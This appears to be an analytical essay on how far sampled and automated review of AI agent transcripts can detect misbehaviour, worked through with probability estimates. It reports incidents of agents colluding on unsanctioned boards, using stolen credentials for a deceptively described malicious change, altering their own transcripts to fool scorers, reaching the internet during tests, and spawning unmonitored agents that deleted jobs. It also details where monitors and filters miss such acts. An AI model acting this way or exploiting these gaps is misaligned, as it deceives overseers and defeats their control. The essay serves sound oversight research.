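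Wijk and colleagues found it hard to check the analysis agents' work by hand, because a snippet or message often made little sense without a lot of surrounding context. The agents on the board had developed their own vocabulary. For example, they called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen an answer obtained by cheating, because they expected the scorer to detect this. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a joint project, and learned only on their last visit that it was an agent's name. Reading a few more steps on either side of a snippet might not have corrected that mistake.

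The analysis agents' reports were also hard to check. They came to well over a thousand pages and often did not highlight the most important findings. At 500 words a page, reading a thousand pages takes about 33 hours, a large part of a six-day investigation. The investigators therefore had to rely on many conclusions they could not verify.

The investigators caught some errors, though not always quickly. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended on how the investigators phrased a question. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while looser definitions gave about 50%.

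GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then asked another analysis agent, using the same model, to review the case. It showed the same bias, suggesting that the original account might have *overstated* the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

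Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysis agents had deceived them. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack, and reading about agents that cooperated against their instructions might have made the model more likely to protect those agents. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed any. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have reduced this risk, as would planting known cases among the transcripts.

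These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The messages and the transcripts are separate records of the same events, and together they leave little doubt that the board existed and that hundreds of agents joined the attack. Conclusions about the agents' motives depend more on the analysis agents' summaries. So do conclusions that something did *not* happen, because people saw mainly what the analysis agents selected to report. The investigators think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human team could have covered this much material in six days.

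### Records that agents had altered

Agents had altered at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, so that some steps did not show what had happened. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. When the agents gave a reason for their interest in tampering, they said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the automated search for alterations missed some that the investigators knew about, so the true share is probably higher. Subtler changes would also have been harder to find.

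The detection formulas assume that a step in the record shows what the agent did. If an agent has replaced a harmful step in the record with a harmless one, the recognition rate for that step is zero, however carefully someone reads it. A second reader wouldn't help, because they would see the same false record. Reading more steps helps only if one of them reveals the change.

If 7% of transcripts contain an alteration, a random sample of 20 has a 77% chance of including at least one. A reviewer who sees only a few excerpts from each transcript would still probably miss the altered steps. Alterations are also unlikely to be spread at random, since an agent has most reason to change the steps that look worst. A sample with no visible misbehavior therefore puts an upper limit only on the rate of visible misbehavior. To learn more, reviewers would have to compare some of the recorded steps with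 a separate record that the agents could not change, such as network logs kept on another system.

### The terms of access

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, none of which was about how the behavior arose in training. Some critics argued online that the agents' coordination had begun before June 26 and that the investigators should have asked for the earlier records. If OpenAI refused, these critics said, the investigators should have either withdrawn publicly or described the gap prominently.

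The objection is stronger for the causes of the incident than for the events themselves. The investigators could trace how the main message board began because they had a transcript from the agent that started it. But OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, and the investigators could not examine how that behavior arose. They state in their report that both the earlier incidents and the origins of the behavior were out of scope.

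OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment but received the computing credits for free.

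They also acknowledge that they knew their report could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI provided more data after they pointed out gaps. Still, readers cannot tell which passages would have been harsher without that concern.

METR's later agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents is broader in some respects. It runs for eight weeks, with a possible extension, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

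### Anthropic's search for internet access

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether its own models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed this could have happened. A week after the review began, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A random sample would have needed about 55,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six, so a targeted search made sense.

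Anthropic relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In August, while assembling records for METR, staff discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

The sampling frame failed because the missed transcripts were not on the list and so could not be selected for review. A more accurate monitor, a second reader or a random sample of the 141,000 would not have found them, since each would have relied on the same incomplete list. Finding such a gap requires comparing the list with one compiled in another way, such as a log of every test the company ran. Assembling the records for METR exposed the gap by accident.

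Before Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter to the company that it had not fully answered questions about which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Readers need answers like these to interpret the count of three incidents.

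Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. They included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as records from training, subagents and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review:

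9.2 million / 481 million ≈ 1.9%.

Even this small share, 9.2 million transcripts, would take people more than 150,000 hours to read at one minute each. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but limited evidence about its recall. Even if those incidents were a random sample of all such incidents, finding four out of four would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a recall as low as 47%. They were not a random sample, because all four came from tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the scan. An incident that left no web address or similar trace in its transcript might not have reached Claude.

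A random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the filter held back could reveal a common type of miss, but not a rare one. If people read 3,000 of them and found nothing, up to 0.1% of the 472 million, or about 470,000 transcripts, could still be bad. For incidents this rare, testing the filter on different kinds of planted cases would be more informative.

Anthropic's reviewers, like the analysis agents at OpenAI, were too ready to accept an agent's own explanation. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet was a simulation. Further experiments, including one that showed Claude the tool outputs in isolation, changed that assessment. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

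### Routine monitoring

Both investigations began with a known incident, but developers' routine monitoring has to detect misbehavior that nobody has reported. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) described a monitor that checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code carried out for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model removed common false alarms, and a summarizing tool condensed the remaining transcripts. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or about one for every 500 flags.

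Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company was scanning more of its internal traffic by April. One monitor saw only the agent's responses, including its reasoning, while another also saw the prompts, which contain earlier parts of the session. The rates below apply to most employees.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor saw | Share scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with reasoning, from the most common agent software | Response only | 100% |
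| Other responses with reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Actions by the most common agent software | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and response | A further 0.02% |

The monitor that saw prompts also checked everything the other monitor flagged. The rates were about the same in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the company's next report.

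A low scanning rate matters less for long runs, because each action is another chance for a scan. If the 0.2% rate applied independently to each action, a run of 1,900 actions would have a 98% chance of at least one scan. But a scan only helps if the monitor flags the action. If it flags half of the actions it scans, the chance of at least one flag is 85%. If it flags 1%, as Anthropic's offline monitor did when it had access to Mythos 5's reasoning, the chance is under 4%.

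After the scan, an automated filter discards about 95% of the flags from the monitor that sees prompts. A model then condenses the rest by summarizing it in pieces and then summarizing those summaries. Researchers read about 50 trajectories a week and escalate those that seem serious. At 30 minutes each, that is about 25 hours of reading.

| Stage | Hugging Face investigation | Anthropic's wider scan | Anthropic's routine monitoring, April 2026 |
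|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | 481 million transcripts | Most internal agent use, but not training or most tests |
| Initial filter | Text search for agents connected with the incident | Signs of internet access, which passed on 1.9% | Monitors on 0.02% to 100% of traffic |
| Further selection | Analysis agents picked snippets | Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts | A filter discarded most flags and a model summarized the rest |

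Anthropic tested the later stages of its monitoring by adding five transcripts of staged misbehavior to a day's traffic. Four reached the end of the process, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share that reaches the end is 28% to 99%. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring how this affects recall, so even a larger test would soon be out of date.

Real incidents have also been lost at this stage. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both cases, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks the filter probably discarded them because it focuses on the most dangerous behavior. A team that measured only how often its monitor raised a flag would have counted both cases as successes.

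People can also mishandle a case after it reaches them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags on flawed training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have. In the February report, Anthropic said that asking employees to approve Claude Code's commands seemed to be a weak safeguard, and that making a command look relevant to the task could be enough to defeat it. It thought this was probably because people become less cautious when almost none of these checks turn up anything malicious. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams noticed agents communicating without authorization in late May but did not escalate it.

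In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would reveal serious misbehavior, because the company learned of the break-ins that occurred during its tests only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Anthropic concedes that its work on monitoring had missed such tests, especially those run by third parties. It watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally had automated systems review only a sample of the transcripts afterward. The break-ins are therefore weak evidence about how well the monitors work on ordinary internal use, but they show that good results there reveal little about activity elsewhere.

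Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Another incident, which ai.rud.is describes, shows why the remaining gaps matter. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many jobs. People noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

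## What a limited review can promise

A team that reads only part of its records can make a promise of this form: if misbehavior occurs in at least a given share of these records, and reviewers recognize it at a given rate, the review will find at least one case with a given probability. Suppose a team draws 500 records at random from the many runs its agents completed in March. If at least 1% of those runs contain misbehavior and reviewers recognize it 60% of the time, the probability is

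1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.6)^500 ≈ 95%.

The team can calculate this before anyone starts reading. If the review then finds nothing, that is good evidence that the rate of misbehavior in March was below 1%. It does not show that the March runs were free of misbehavior, or that the April runs will be.

### How the conditions can fail

The promise does not cover misbehavior rarer than the stated rate. At a rate of 0.1%, reviewers have only a 26% chance of finding a case in the same 500 readings. A team may choose 1% because it doesn't have time to rule out anything rarer, but one run that destroys a customer's data could matter more than a hundred that exaggerate their test results.

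The recognition rate is also uncertain. If the team measured its 60% on 20 planted cases, the true rate could be as low as 36%, and the probability of finding a case would then be about 84%. Real cases may also be harder to recognize than planted ones. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), discusses this problem for AI companies that review their own agents' work after the fact. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI replies that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

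GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of agent outputs they monitor, the share of staged attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the time from attack to detection. Multiplying the first three gives an estimate of the share of real attacks the company would respond to. For example, if a company monitored 90% of outputs, half of the staged attacks reached a reviewer, and reviewers escalated 80% of those, the company would respond to about 36% of real attacks. This estimate assumes that real attacks resemble the staged ones and are no more common in unmonitored outputs.

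GovAI faults Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag staged attacks but not how often those attacks remain flagged after the later filters. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains some information on this. By thezvi's account, the filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases they also discarded most of the real positives.

A company's promise to monitor its AI agents is easier to check when it is split into specific claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six that independent evaluators working inside a company could test. Three of them are that monitors cover all internal use of agents, that they would detect an agent operating without authorization, and that they can be trusted. To test the claim about detection, evaluators would need to specify a detection rate, because no monitor detects everything.

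### Activity outside the review

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company found that from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers had not covered the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

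The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged traffic, so reviewers saw nothing from these platforms. A team that checked only the log of flags, however carefully, would have seen no sign of a problem.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could examine them later. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message from people, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

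None of the 30 showed clear misuse, but if they came from the 378 flagged exercises, up to about 34 of the 378 could still involve it, at 95% confidence. The larger uncertainty is what the model failed to flag, because staff did not read a random sample of the other transcripts, according to The Next Web. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did not increase real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

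This case involved possible misuse by people, not misbehavior by agents, but the same kind of failure could hide either. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company now thinks it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere undetected. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic discovered the January break-in only in August, which supports that view.

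A team can look for such gaps by sending a test request through every route to its models and checking that a flag appears in the log. If Anthropic had done this on the feedback platforms, the missing flag would have revealed the problem immediately. The method works only for routes someone remembers to test, so the team also needs an independent list of routes, such as one from billing or access records.

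Even very high coverage can leave a lot of activity unreviewed. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* (miclchen) describes a monitor that covers about 99.9% of a developer's internal coding traffic and has processed tens of millions of trajectories in five months. The remaining 0.1% could amount to tens of thousands of trajectories. Most of this uncovered traffic comes from custom or local setups, where agents may have unusual permissions, so the rate of misbehavior in the covered traffic may not apply there. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in the company's monitoring.

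### When the agent repeats the act

A review that would probably miss a single bad act is much more likely to catch at least one if the agent keeps repeating it. If reviewers read a random 5% of steps and recognize 60% of the misbehavior in them, their chance of catching each bad act is again q = 0.03. If the catches are independent, the chance of catching at least one of k acts is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

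| Number of acts | Chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 23 | 50% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 99 | 95% |

The median first catch comes at the 23rd act, when the chance that reviewers have caught at least one act passes 50%. The mean is 1/q, or about the 33rd act. It is higher than the median because the agent sometimes goes uncaught for a long time. About one time in twenty, reviewers catch none of the first 98 acts.

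This may be good enough for small harms that can be corrected. If an agent overcharges customers by $20 at a time, the overcharges total about $670 on average by the time a reviewer catches one. The team then knows what to look for, so it can search the stored records for other affected customers, refund them and fix the agent.

Delay adds to the harm. If the agent overcharges ten customers a day and reviewers read each day's records a week later, it will overcharge another 70 customers before reviewers first catch it, raising the average total from 33 to about 103. This is why GovAI wants companies to report the time from attack to detection along with the detection rate.

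The calculation also assumes that reviewers have an independent 60% chance of recognizing each act. Suppose instead that 60% of reviewers always recognize this kind of overcharging and the rest never do. With one reviewer, the chance of catching at least one of 50 acts falls from 78% to about 55%, and it can't exceed 60% however many acts there are. Rotating reviewers would help, unless they all miss the same kind of act.

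### A single irreversible act

An agent can destroy the only copy of a database with a single deletion. The review has a 3% chance of catching it, and because the deletion isn't repeated, reviewers get no second chance. Reading every step would raise the chance to 60%. Getting above 95% would take four independent readers of the entire transcript, and they would still catch the deletion only after the data was gone.

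Repeated chances to catch an agent can still help if it has to prepare. Anthropic's August report makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats. According to thezvi's summary, its argument about reversible threats is that a model would have to think about the plan a great deal to succeed even once, and monitoring would catch it at least once. If each preparatory step has a 3% chance of being caught, the chance of discovery is 78% for a plan with 50 such steps but only 14% for a plan with five.

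thezvi doubts that the preparation would look different from the minor misbehavior that developers already detect and tolerate. If reviewers recognized only 10% of the preparatory steps for what they were, the chance of discovery over 50 steps would fall to 22%. The argument is therefore strongest for long plans with distinctive steps, and for an irreversible act the discovery also has to come early enough for someone to step in.

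In the Hugging Face incident, there may have been enough time to act before the breach. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier. That system was not running at the time. The estimate also concerns an incident OpenAI already understood, so it is weaker evidence about incidents nobody has seen yet.

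### Review before or after an action

A team that reviews an agent's actions before they take effect can prevent harm, so it can state how often it would stop a harmful action. Review afterward can only limit further harm, help repair the damage and show what went wrong, so a team that relies on it can instead state how often it would discover a harmful action and how soon.

Suppose ten of the 1,000 steps in the running example are irreversible payments, deletions or publications. If software pauses the agent before each of them, a reviewer can read the proposed action and the four steps before it, which uses the whole budget of 50 steps. At the same recognition rate, the reviewer would stop 60% of the harmful acts among those ten. Random review of the same number of steps would find 3% of them, after they had already happened.

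This leaves no time for the other 950 steps, so the team would need to set aside some review time for reading steps at random. The team also has to list the irreversible actions in advance, because any action missing from the list would go ahead without a pause. The reviewer's task is harder in one respect, because the action's result is not yet available. If nearly every request is harmless, reviewers may start approving them without much thought, as Anthropic suspects its employees did with Claude Code's commands.

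The main drawback of pausing agents for review is delay. *AI Safety at the Frontier, Paper Highlights of December 2025* notes that the delays are substantial, especially when many agents work in parallel and all have to wait at once. Reviewing afterward avoids this. The coding monitor that miclchen describes checks each session within 30 minutes of its end, so it can stop an agent from repeating a mistake the next day but can't stop anything in the session itself.

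Organizations have moved toward earlier review because of recent incidents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents in one of them took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has since added real-time monitoring and tightened controls on internet access. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates. Real-time monitoring helps only if a person or an automated system can respond in time. A person alerted within a minute can still be too late to stop a command that takes a second, so the most dangerous actions need an automatic block or pause.

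### How long a promise lasts

A recognition rate applies to the agents, tasks and monitors on which the team measured it. If a new model makes misbehavior harder to recognize and the rate falls from 60% to 30%, the March review's 95% chance of finding a case drops to 78%. The team would need to read about 1,000 records instead of 500 to get back to 95%, and would have to measure the rate again to know this.

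AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to the primer, many monitoring techniques are new, their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

While testing new models before release, AISI has also tracked the properties that make monitoring possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected. Research on AI control studies how to safely use AI systems that may be untrustworthy. In tests, using a less capable but trusted model to direct scarce human review has reduced undetected harm, though the results hold only for the settings and models tested.

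A team should therefore attach a date and a model version to its promise, and measure recognition again whenever the agent or the monitor changes. It should also keep the raw transcripts, as Anthropic did with its contractor traffic, so it can search them again when it learns of a new kind of misbehavior or gets a better monitor.
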